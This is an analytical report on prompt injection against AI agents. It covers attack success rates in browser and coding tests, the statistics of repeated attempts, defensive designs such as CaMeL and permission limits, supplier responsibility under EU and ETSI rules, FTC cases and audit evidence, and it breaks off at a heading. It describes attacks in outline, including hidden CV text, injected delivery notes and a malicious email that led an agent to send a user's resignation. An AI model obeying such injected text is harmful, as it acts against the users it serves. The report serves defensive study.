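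The improved safeguards for Opus 4.5 cut successful attacks in the browser test by more than four fifths. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers that detect an injection and the way the system steers the model after a detection, but it reported only the combined effect. This leaves a similar question open about how much each change contributed.

Other parts of a system can also make injection easier. Fable 5.1 comes with a separate classifier that looks for misuse in cyberattacks and passes suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Without screening, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and Anthropic found that every success had come through Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but those may have contained the milder attacks, because the classifier had already passed on the requests it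 flagged.

The same arrangement probably explains why Opus 5 did worse in September against the original coding attacker. Its rate rose from 0.56% in July, when the test did not include the switch to another model, to 2.68% in September, when Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. Testing the model alone would not have shown this, so a company needs results for the system as it will run it.

### One attempt and many attempts

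An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the formula subtracts this from 1 to get the chance that at least one succeeds. In Gray Swan's July results for Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, so the formula predicts a 3.0% chance of success within 15 attempts. The published rate was 2.0%.

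Rounding explains most of the gap. A rate published as 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, and the formula gives 2.2% for that rate. The rest probably comes from some scenarios being harder than others.

In a hypothetical set of 100 scenarios, no attack ever works in 98, and each attempt works 10% of the time in the other two. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.2%, the same as for Opus 5. After 15 attempts, the attacker will have succeeded in only 1.6% of scenarios on average, because extra attempts help only in the two vulnerable ones. Even 1,000 attempts would not take the rate above 2%. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance in every scenario instead, 1,000 attempts would succeed in about 86% of them.

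Other published results show the same pattern. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from another Gray Swan benchmark, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, September | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
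| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates every time, and by a wide margin in the last three rows. Real attackers could still do better than it predicts, because an "attempt" in Gray Swan's July test meant trying one of 1,130 attacks that people had already written for other models. Nobody rewrote an attack after seeing Opus 5 resist it. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first.

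The two rows for Opus 5 also show how much the choice of attacks can change a result. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate within 15 attempts had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. The switch to an older model for some requests was also new, so the added attacks may not account for the whole increase.

Attempts are also related when an attacker sends one email to many users of the same assistant, because the same model reads the same words each time. If the success rate is 0.2% and each email goes to 1,000 users, most emails might work on none of their assistants and an exceptional one on hundreds, rather than each working on about two. Anthropic warns that a successful email could compromise every agent that summarises it.

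### What zero successes can show

No attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser environments when Opus 5 ran with auto mode. The true rate could still be above zero, because a rare event may not occur in a small test. If attackers could succeed in a share r of environments, the chance of no successes in 129 would be (1 − r)¹²⁹, which falls to 5% when r is about 2.3%. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is therefore about 2.3%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests.

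Making ten attempts in each environment does not tighten the bound much, because attempts against the same page and the same task are closely related. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give a bound of 0.23%. For the 110 environments in the September test, the bound is about 2.7%.

Both bounds hold only if the environments are a random sample of the attacks the product will meet, and they are not. Anthropic selected high-quality attacks and made sure the model saw every one, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But Anthropic says it took the attacks in the September test from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7 and ran them on newer models, so a skilled attacker targeting auto mode would be a harder test. The true rate could be well below 2.3% for someone who visits ordinary websites and well above it for the target of a determined attacker.

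A result of zero successful attacks can also become outdated. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 coding attempts in February, but in July an attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios against the newer Opus 5. The attacker may have improved, since Gray Swan trains it on earlier models, so these results don't show that Opus 5 is the weaker model. The September results give a cleaner comparison because the original and stronger attackers were tested on the same 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 without screening, the success rate was 2.68% for the original attacker and 90.93% for the stronger one.

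### Have newer models nearly solved the browser case?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* argues that the July result is a major advance, and considerable evidence supports this. In the same 129 environments, the attack success rate against the model alone fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. The attacks came from professionals, and none of the environments had appeared in training. Software checked whether the attacker's goal had been reached, which left little room for generous scoring.

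The result also held up fairly well in September. With auto mode on, attackers failed in all 110 environments against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They succeeded once against Fable 5, after the session had switched to Opus 4.8. Real attackers also rarely know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may get them caught.

Someone deciding whether to let an agent browse the web could reasonably give these results a lot of weight. Against the attacks in circulation today, an agent with auto mode is probably far safer than agents were a year earlier. If the agent can do only modest damage, the remaining risk may well be acceptable.

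Calling the problem solved would still be too strong. The Decoder points out that the zero depends on auto mode, and that Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 with auto mode off. The result therefore applies to the product with that setting on, and a company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 would not automatically get it. The results also omit how often auto mode blocked legitimate actions, which a buyer would need to know to judge how much it disrupts normal use.

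The coding results are the main reason for caution. Opus 5 also looked strong in the coding tests until Gray Swan trained a better attacker. Anthropic considers that attacker far better equipped than a real one because it trained on the same scenarios used in the test, and the 90.93% figure does not predict what would happen to an ordinary programmer. But nobody has published a browser test in which an equally strong attacker trains against auto mode. In the browser tests of Chen and colleagues, attacks that rarely worked at first often succeeded after repeated revision.

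The published evidence therefore indicates that browser attacks succeed much less often. It does not show that none can succeed, and Anthropic does not claim this. Auto mode's second layer is also a classifier, so an attacker might find a harmful action that it classifies as harmless, just as attackers have found wording that gets past input filters.

### Limits that ordinary software enforces

A deterministic limit is a rule on what the system may do, enforced by ordinary software instead of a model. One example is the rule that the email assistant may write only to its owner's contacts. The software checks each address against a list, and the result is the same however persuasive the stranger's email was. A limit like this can support the claim that no attack can succeed, but only for the harm it covers.

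#### Design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build such limits in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, because the model does not read them |
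| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | The content of a planned action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without access to tools | The values that the reading model returns |
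| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and software runs it | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text that later steps do not need | Any step that happens before the removal |

The map-reduce pattern would suit the recruiter from the first section. A separate model would read each CV and return only a score. A candidate who hid text in their CV might still get a higher score than they deserved, but could not change anyone else's score or make the system send an email.

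Each pattern gives up some flexibility. An agent that plans everything in advance cannot change its plan in response to something it reads, even when a helpful colleague wrote it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they recommend building agents for particular jobs.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, develops the last idea about programs further. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) present it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose the owner of the email assistant asks it to send a budget to the address in Priya's latest message. CaMeL would proceed as follows:

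1. A planning model reads the owner's request, but not the message. It writes a short program that finds the message, extracts the address, fetches the budget and sends it.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the address.
3. Software runs the program and keeps a label on every value that records where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software compares the labels with a policy. The policy might allow the budget to go only to people who already have access to it, and require the owner's approval for anyone else.

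An injection in Priya's message cannot add a step, because the planning model has finished the program before the message is opened. It might get the second model to return a stranger's address, but the software would stop the email because the stranger has no access to the budget.

CaMeL guarantees that the agent takes only actions that the program contains and the policy permits. This assumes that the owner's request is honest, the labels are correct, the software has no relevant bugs and the policy is sensible. If the policy lets the budget go anywhere, CaMeL will send it to the stranger. The guarantee also does not cover false information, so a message could still cause a misleading summary.

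Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. Organisations also have to write and maintain policies, and owners who receive too many approval requests may start approving them without reading them.

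#### Permissions that follow the author

Another limit, which David C favours, reduces the agent's permissions to those of whoever wrote the content it is reading. A stranger has no right to open the owner's calendar, so the agent loses access to the calendar while it handles the stranger's email. If the software enforces this fully, a successful injection lets the stranger do only what they could already have done directly.

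The software has to identify the author, which is often difficult. A colleague may forward a stranger's email, several people may edit one document, and a sender's address may be forged. The safest rule for mixed content is to allow only what every author may do. The reduced permissions must also last as long as the text, or anything the model has written from it, remains in the prompt. Otherwise an injected instruction could take effect once the assistant regains access to the calendar.

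If the stranger is a customer who proposes a meeting on Tuesday, the assistant can no longer check whether the owner is free, which is the help she wanted. She could check the calendar herself, or the software could pass on only a yes or no about that time, though this would tell the customer a little about her day.

#### Safe Url

OpenAI's Safe Url covers a narrower danger. An injected agent can leak information just by opening a link, because the website's owner can read any private data in the web address. Safe Url checks whether information from the conversation would go to a third party. If so, OpenAI either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the link and tells the agent to find another way.

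For links that an agent opens automatically, OpenAI has also described a check against an independent index of public web pages. If the index already contained the exact address before the conversation, nobody can have written the user's private data into that address. This holds however the attacker words the request, because the check does not depend on software recognising an injection.

The check requires an index that contains no private addresses, and software that checks every page a link redirects to. An attacker who controls many indexed pages might also learn something from which one the agent opens. New pages and personal links, such as a link to confirm a booking, will often be missing from the index, so the user has to approve them or do without. The check also doesn't establish whether a page's content is trustworthy. An agent could open a well-known public page, leak no data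 in the address, and still be misled by a false instruction there.

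## Who answers for the claim that sanitised input is safe

When a filter misses an injection, the money is often lost by someone other than the company that advertised the filter. A customer-service agent may combine one company's model with another's filter, inside software that a third company built for a retailer. Each of these three companies can make a true statement about its own part, while the retailer's customers hear that the whole agent is safe.

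### Four roles in one customer-service agent

Answering for a control involves four roles. Someone makes the claim, for instance in an advertisement or a reply to a buyer's security questionnaire. Someone operates the control by running the filter, sending it the right text and acting on its results. Someone owns the residual risk, with the authority to accept it, pay to reduce it or switch the system off. Someone attests to the control by examining evidence and stating whether it works. One organisation can take all four roles, but if it attests to its own claim, a reviewer learns little beyond the claim itself.

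A person can be harmed by a risk they don't own. If the agent gives a customer's address to a stranger, the customer suffers the harm, but nobody asked them to accept the risk.

Suppose a retailer has an agent that answers customers, looks up their orders and refunds up to £100. A software agency built the agent on an AI developer's model, and the retailer bought a filter from a security vendor.

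| Who | What they claim | What they operate | What risk they own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model resisted injections in tests | The model and its built-in safeguards | The risk to its own service |
| Filter vendor | The share of attacks the filter detects | The classifier and its updates | Whatever liability its contract accepts |
| Application builder | That the agent screens all untrusted input | The code that sends text to the filter and acts on the result | The cost of fixing defects, if the contract includes it |
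| Retailer | That customers can safely use the agent | The refund limit, the filter's settings and the response to alarms | Wrong refunds and leaked customer data |
| Customer | Nothing | Any confirmation the agent asks for | None, though they may suffer the harm |

All of them except the customer can report on their own part, but none is independent. The retailer could hire an outside tester to examine the whole agent and report on it. If the tester examined only the filter, the report would not cover the builder's code or the retailer's settings.

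According to its documentation, Check Point's commercial filter *Prompt Defense* detects attacks but relies on the customer's application to block them, warn the user or flag them for security staff. The application also has to submit its tools' results for screening.

Suppose a fraudster hides an injection in a delivery note, and the agent refunds £100 for a parcel that arrived safely. If the builder screened customers' messages but never sent delivery notes to the filter, the builder's claim to screen all untrusted input was false, and the vendor's detection rate had no bearing on the loss. If the filter flagged the note but the retailer had set the application only to record alarms, the retailer operated the control badly.

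The filter may also have read the note and passed it as harmless. In that case everyone may have kept their promises, because a vendor that claims to detect 99% of attacks has not promised to detect this one. The £100 was part of the residual risk, which the retailer owns. The retailer loses the money first in every case, but another party is at fault in only some of them.

### What suppliers promise

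When the US security company CrowdStrike (2025) launched its prompt filter, it told customers in a press release that they could "stop prompt injection" in real time. The company's president promised "complete protection across our customers' AI infrastructure". The company also mentioned research into more than 180 known injection techniques, but attackers can invent others.

On its current product page, CrowdStrike claims 99% "detection efficacy of prompt attacks", which a footnote attributes to internal benchmark testing. The page doesn't include a false positive rate or state whether the attackers in the test could adapt, which made a very large difference to other filters.

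When Check Point announced that it would buy Lakera, the maker of another filter, it put Lakera's detection rate above 98% and its false positive rate below 0.5%. In Li and Liu's 2024 test, Lakera's filter missed nearly half of the attacks. Both results could be right, because the product may have improved and the test texts were probably different. But a retailer cannot tell from either result how well the filter would work on its own customers' complaints.

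Model developers tend to promise less. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The post describes an attack on OpenAI's browser agent that the company's own automated attacker discovered. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI had retrained the agent against such attacks by the time of the post, but it claims only that this work can reduce the risk and make attacks more expensive.

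Anthropic was similarly careful with its browser results for Claude Opus 4.5. It wrote that no browser agent is immune and that it published the figures "to demonstrate progress, not to claim the problem is solved". The same post opens by saying the model sets a new standard for robustness, so a company can evidently advertise an improvement without claiming to have eliminated the risk.

The companies' wording may differ partly because of what they sell. A filter vendor sells protection, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents whose failures customers can see. Warnings also help OpenAI and Anthropic, because a user who has read that the problem is unsolved will find it harder to complain later. OpenAI ends its post by asking users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check its confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. This advice is sensible, but it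 makes users operate part of the control.

In an NCSC post, David C warns buyers about products claimed to "stop" prompt injection, and writes that security teams and risk owners need to know it "will remain a residual risk" that no product can fully remove. At the retailer, the manager who approves the agent needs to know this. If the manager has seen only the words "complete protection", the retailer has accepted a risk that nobody with authority knew about.

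### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The Act covers providers that put systems on the EU market even if they are based outside it (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

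Articles 13, 15 and 26 contain the duties most relevant to a filter, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. Software that scores CVs would normally count as high-risk because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, while an agent that handles complaints about kettles normally would not. The retailer still has to protect its customers' details under EU data protection law, but it could not cite compliance with these three articles as evidence.

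They do not apply to the recruiter yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses on the Act's list, including recruitment. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that should turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

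#### What the provider must build and disclose

Article 15 requires the provider to design a high-risk system with an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. A job candidate is allowed to submit a CV but not to alter how the software scores it, so hidden text that raises the score probably falls under this rule.

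The article's list of attacks includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which seems to cover prompt injection, though the article does not name it. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks. They do not have to make attacks impossible, so a provider could comply while some risk remained, but it might not comply if it relied on a filter that it knew to be weak.

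Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions that state the tested and expected level of robustness and cybersecurity, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. If a provider knows that its filter stops 98% of familiar attacks but far fewer new ones, it would probably have to tell the recruiter both facts.

#### What the deployer and the filter vendor must do

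Article 26 requires the recruiter to use the system according to those instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The recruiter must also monitor the system and keep its logs. If the recruiter has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. A recruiter that skipped the human checks in the instructions could not easily put all the blame on the provider.

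A filter vendor is usually neither the provider nor the deployer of the finished system. Article 25 requires a written agreement between such a supplier and the provider, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its own duties. Some free and open-source components are exempt. A company that builds recruitment software could use this article to ask the vendor for the test behind a 99% claim.

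For most companies, the maximum fine for breaching the duties of a provider or deployer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Nobody yet knows how authorities will use these powers. They have not yet had the chance to decide what level of protection against prompt injection is "appropriate", or whether a purchased filter with a good benchmark score would be enough.

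### Roles in the ETSI standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, sets out a more detailed division of duties in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. Companies do not have to follow the standard unless a law or contract requires it.

The standard defines developers, who create or adapt an AI model or system; system operators, who deploy or maintain one; data custodians, who control permissions for the data; and end-users. The vendor of a trained filter would count as a developer. The retailer is a system operator, and also a developer if it adapts the model itself. ETSI notes that its developers can be "providers" under the AI Act and its operators "deployers", but the match is not exact.

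Several provisions bear directly on a bought-in filter. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Provision | Who must act | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the security risks of an outside component before using it | Developer or operator | Shall |
| Tell operators about threats that the developer cannot resolve | Developer | Shall |
| Pass this information on to end-users | Operator | Shall |
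| Explain the system's limitations and likely failures to end-users | Operator | Shall |
| Obtain assurance that an outside party can handle the risks it is responsible for | Operator | Should |
| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Developer and operator | Should |

Under the standard, a vendor that knows its filter cannot stop every injection must tell the retailer, and the retailer must tell its users. An advertisement promising complete protection would be hard to reconcile with those disclosures. But the standard only recommends independent testing, so a retailer could meet every requirement while relying entirely on the vendor's own numbers.

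ETSI also requires developers, data custodians and operators to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data and inputs when designing the model. It defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, so this definition doesn't guarantee that sanitised input contains nothing malicious. A developer can therefore truthfully claim to sanitise input in line with the ETSI standard even if attackers can still fool the system.

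### When an exaggerated claim breaks US law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its policy statement (FTC, 1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before they publish it. A company that makes a claim without evidence breaks the rule even if the claim later proves true, although the FTC may then decide not to pursue the case. The rule also covers implied claims, and a company that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim.

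How much evidence a company needs depends partly on the consequences of a false claim, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts consider reasonable. For prompt injection, experts increasingly consider tests against a fixed set of known attacks inadequate, as Nasr and colleagues argue. If buyers reasonably understood "stop prompt injection" to mean that no attack gets through, testing alone could not support the claim. The FTC does not appear to have ruled on this wording, and a vendor could reply that business customers know no security product is perfect.

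#### Two detectors that did not match their advertising

The FTC has acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC's complaint cited independent tests in which the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. It alleged that Workado had trained the model to classify only academic writing, although the company had advertised a much wider range of training material. Injection filters have also done well on one kind of text and badly on another, so a vendor that publishes a single accuracy figure for one takes a similar risk.

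In 2025, the FTC approved a final order that bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence. CyberScoop interprets the order to mean that the company must repeat its tests whenever it makes such a claim and update the software for newer models. A similar rule for injection filters would be demanding, because both attacks and models change quickly.

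The FTC alleged that Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners, had falsely advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In 2022, one school's scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. When the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. An injection filter's threshold involves the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. A vendor would mislead its customers in much the same way if it advertised the detection rate at one setting and the false alarm rate at another.

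The court order accompanying the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) covers claims about detection, false alarms and test results. It defines competent and reliable evidence as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel their contracts, so the FTC can help organisations that buy a product as well as individual consumers.

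The complaint also accused Evolv of misusing the role of attester by describing a report on its scanners as the work of a "fully independent" third party. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv had helped to design the experiment and worked with the testers to remove unfavourable findings. A retailer that receives an "independent" test of a filter therefore has reason to ask who designed and paid for the test and who could edit the report.

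#### What these cases leave open

Both companies settled, so no court weighed the evidence in either case. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing. A federal appeals court upheld the 1984 decision to which the FTC attached its policy, but that case did not involve AI.

Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* notes that the legal provision behind the Workado case does not allow fines for first-time violations. Once a company is under an order, each further violation can cost it up to $53,088. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standard of evidence for claims about AI performance is still developing.

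In October 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguarding practices and marketing materials. The FTC could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with what the safeguards did.

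The inquiry is unresolved. A demand for documents is a way to gather evidence and does not mean that either company broke the law. The inquiry concerns safeguards in general, so it may end without settling anything about prompt injection.

### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

Because so many parties are involved, each can blame another. The vendor can say that the builder installed the filter wrongly, the builder can say that the retailer chose the settings, and the retailer can say that it relied on the vendor's expertise. The customer, who cannot see any of these arrangements, may get no answer.

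Some published contracts support this worry. Under *CrowdStrike License Add-Ons* (2025), eSentire resells additional CrowdStrike products "as-is", disclaims every warranty, including fitness for a particular purpose, and refers clients to CrowdStrike's own terms. If a product did not work, the client would have little in this contract to support a complaint against eSentire.

The client would still have a contract with the maker, CrowdStrike, because CrowdStrike applies its own terms to orders placed through resellers. Those terms make the customer solely responsible for deciding whether its use of a product is lawful. They also define an "error" as a reproducible failure to perform substantially as the product's documentation describes. A retailer that wanted to hold CrowdStrike to a promise would therefore be safer getting it into the documentation or the contract than relying on an advertisement.

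Another clause bars customers from running stress tests on CrowdStrike's products or publishing data about their performance, though they may compare them with other products for internal use. A vendor has legitimate reasons for such a rule, since uncontrolled tests can disrupt a shared service and competitors can publish unfair comparisons. But an adaptive attack on the filter could well count as a stress test, so the retailer might be responsible for a risk that it isn't allowed to measure without special permission.

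The usual reply is that organisations can settle responsibility in advance by naming risk owners and writing contracts. The ETSI standard defines the main roles but does not fully settle who owns the risk, although the trade publication AI News says it "resolves" that question. Eleven of the standard's thirteen principles apply primarily to developers and system operators together, so in most cases the companies still have to decide who does what. The standard also allows for one organisation holding several roles at once.

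Contracts can assign much of this responsibility. The retailer's contract with the builder could list every source of text that must go through the filter, including delivery notes. Its contract with the vendor could describe the test behind the detection rate, allow the retailer to hire its own testers and require notice before the classifier changes. The retailer could also name a manager who accepts the remaining risk and can turn off automatic refunds. With a daily cap on refunds, enforced by ordinary software, the manager would know how much the retailer was accepting it could lose through refunds each day.

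These arrangements answer most of the objection as it applies to the companies. They would show who was at fault for the £100 refund in each version of the story, and the retailer would know whether it could recover the money. They fail if the named manager cannot get the evidence or lacks the authority to stop the agent, because the manager would then take the blame for an agent they cannot control.

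These contracts do less for the customer whose address leaked, who signed none of them. A retailer keeps its duties under data protection law even if a vendor agrees to take responsibility, although the retailer may be able to recover some of its costs. The vendor's position is less certain. Courts do not appear to have decided yet who pays when a properly installed filter misses an injection, and the answer may depend on the country, the contract and what the vendor promised before the sale.

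## What evidence shows that a control is adequate

A retailer that has settled who runs its filter and who owns the remaining risk still has to show that the filter is good enough. Auditors assess design adequacy, which is whether a control would meet its aim if it worked as described, and operating effectiveness, which is whether it did work as described over a stated period. An input filter can work as described throughout that period and still have an inadequate design.

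### A filter that works as described and still fails

Suppose the retailer wants to stop outsiders from obtaining refunds they are not owed. According to its documents, the filter scores every incoming message from 0 to 1, and the application blocks anything above 0.8. Both work as documented for six months, but during that time a fraudster rewords a false complaint until it scores 0.6, and the agent pays the refund.

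The filter worked as designed, but that design could not achieve the retailer's aim, because someone who keeps rewording a message can often get it past a classifier.

A control can also be adequately designed but fail in operation. A daily cap on refunds limits the loss whatever a fraudster writes, so its design is adequate for that purpose. But if an employee raises the cap for a November sale and forgets to lower it again, the cap has not operated as described.

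Whether a design is adequate depends on its aim. A filter that is inadequate for other aims might be adequate for blocking well-known injections copied from the internet. An organisation can make almost any filter look adequate by choosing a modest aim or stating none, so a reviewer has to establish the aim first.

### A date or a period

SOC 2 reports, which many software companies give their customers, make a similar distinction. In these, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period and gives an opinion on both design and operating effectiveness, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). Unravel Data's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2023), for example, covers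 1 January to 31 December 2023.

A Type 1 report dated 30 June could establish that the retailer's application was set up to send messages to the filter that day. If an engineer switched the filter off on 1 July, the report would still be correct. A Type 2 report on the second half of the year would have a good chance of exposing the change. The Journal of Accountancy explains that when an examination covers operating effectiveness, the report also describes the accountant's tests and their results. A customer can therefore see whether anyone tested the filter and how.

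Even a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report may provide no evidence about prompt injection. The accountant assesses the controls management describes, and Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that SOC 2 does not cover the risks specific to AI agents. If the description says only that a filter screens incoming messages, the accountant can correctly find no exceptions even if fraudsters got past the filter every week that year.

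### How auditors weigh evidence

Auditors ask whether there is enough evidence, whether it bears on the claim and who produced it.

How much evidence is enough depends on what the reviewer wants to conclude. At the basic level of NIST's guidance on assessing controls, the assessor examines a representative sample. If an auditor picks 25 of the retailer's messages at random and finds that the filter scored all of them, the filter could still plausibly have skipped about 11% of all messages, because the sample is so small. Comparing the total number of texts the model read with the number the filter scored would be much more informative, and software can do it in seconds.

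Half a million records of scored messages show that the filter ran, but not that it stopped a capable attacker. Evidence about one part of a system may also reveal little about the whole. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that runs a certification scheme for AI agents, filed its *Response to Consultation* in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether an organisation adequately controls the agent it built with that model. The retailer's agent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, which the model's developer did not test.

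Evidence is more convincing when it comes from someone with no stake in the result. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), auditors should check that an organisation does not rely only on its suppliers' audits, and that the people who manage its AI systems do not control the assessment. The section on model training security also calls for certifications, audits or third-party assessments in place of a vendor's own assurances.

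AIUC recommends reviewers who are both independent of the developers and suitably skilled. It says that an internal team can qualify.

### Examine, interview and test

NIST's guide to assessing security controls, SP 800-53A, names three methods, and *800-53a*, by revolveruk30, reproduces their definitions. An assessor can examine documents, mechanisms or activities, interview people, or test something by running it under specified conditions and comparing the result with the expected one. Each method produces different evidence about an input filter.

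| Method | What the assessor might do | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Read the design, the filter's settings and a sample of its records | What the filter should do, and whether it ran | Whether it stops attacks |
| Interview | Ask engineers and support staff how they handle failures and alarms | Exceptions and shortcuts that nobody wrote down | Whether the answers are accurate |
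| Test | Send harmless and hostile texts through the agent and compare the results with what should happen | How the filter and agent behave under those conditions | Attacks that nobody tried |

Interviews, inspection and testing work best together. For example, an engineer might mention in an interview that the application lets a message through unscreened if the filter takes more than two seconds to respond. The assessor can then look for this rule in the code and test it by slowing the filter down. The settings page alone would have shown only that the filter was on.

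An auditor who reads someone else's attack report is examining the control, not testing it. An audit can therefore include "evidence of adversarial testing" even though the auditor never tried to fool the agent. Relying on the report may be reasonable if the testers were skilled and independent, but the auditor then has to judge their work as well as read their conclusion.

SP 800-53A leaves open how thorough an assessment must be. Pillitteri, in NIST's abstract of the guide, describes the procedures as easy to tailor to an organisation's tolerance for risk. A supplier that says it followed SP 800-53A still needs to explain which methods it used on the filter and how thoroughly it applied them.

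### What current schemes require

Four schemes often come up when organisations discuss AI security. They differ a good deal in whether anyone has to attack the system.

| Scheme | What it covers | Does it require adversarial testing for prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's control overlays | Security controls adapted to several kinds of AI system | Not yet, because the parts on language models and agents are unpublished |
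| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | The certificate covers management processes, not an agent's resistance to attack |
| AI Controls Matrix | Security controls for AI suppliers and customers | Not in the input control itself, but the guidelines for auditors call for periodic tests |
| AIUC-1 | Individual AI agents | Yes, at least quarterly |

#### NIST's control overlays

NIST publishes a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. An overlay adapts controls from it to a particular kind of system. NIST proposed overlays for AI in August 2025 and renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

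In late October, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed language model assistants and agents as proposed use cases. The only overlay material on the page was a January outline for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts or classifies (NIST, 2026).

Abaya, who summarised the original proposal for the consultancy Pellera, writes that the overlay for language model assistants will address prompt injection. Suppliers cannot yet comply with the overlay. Even when finished, it may bind few companies, since NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as apply to them.

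#### ISO/IEC 42001

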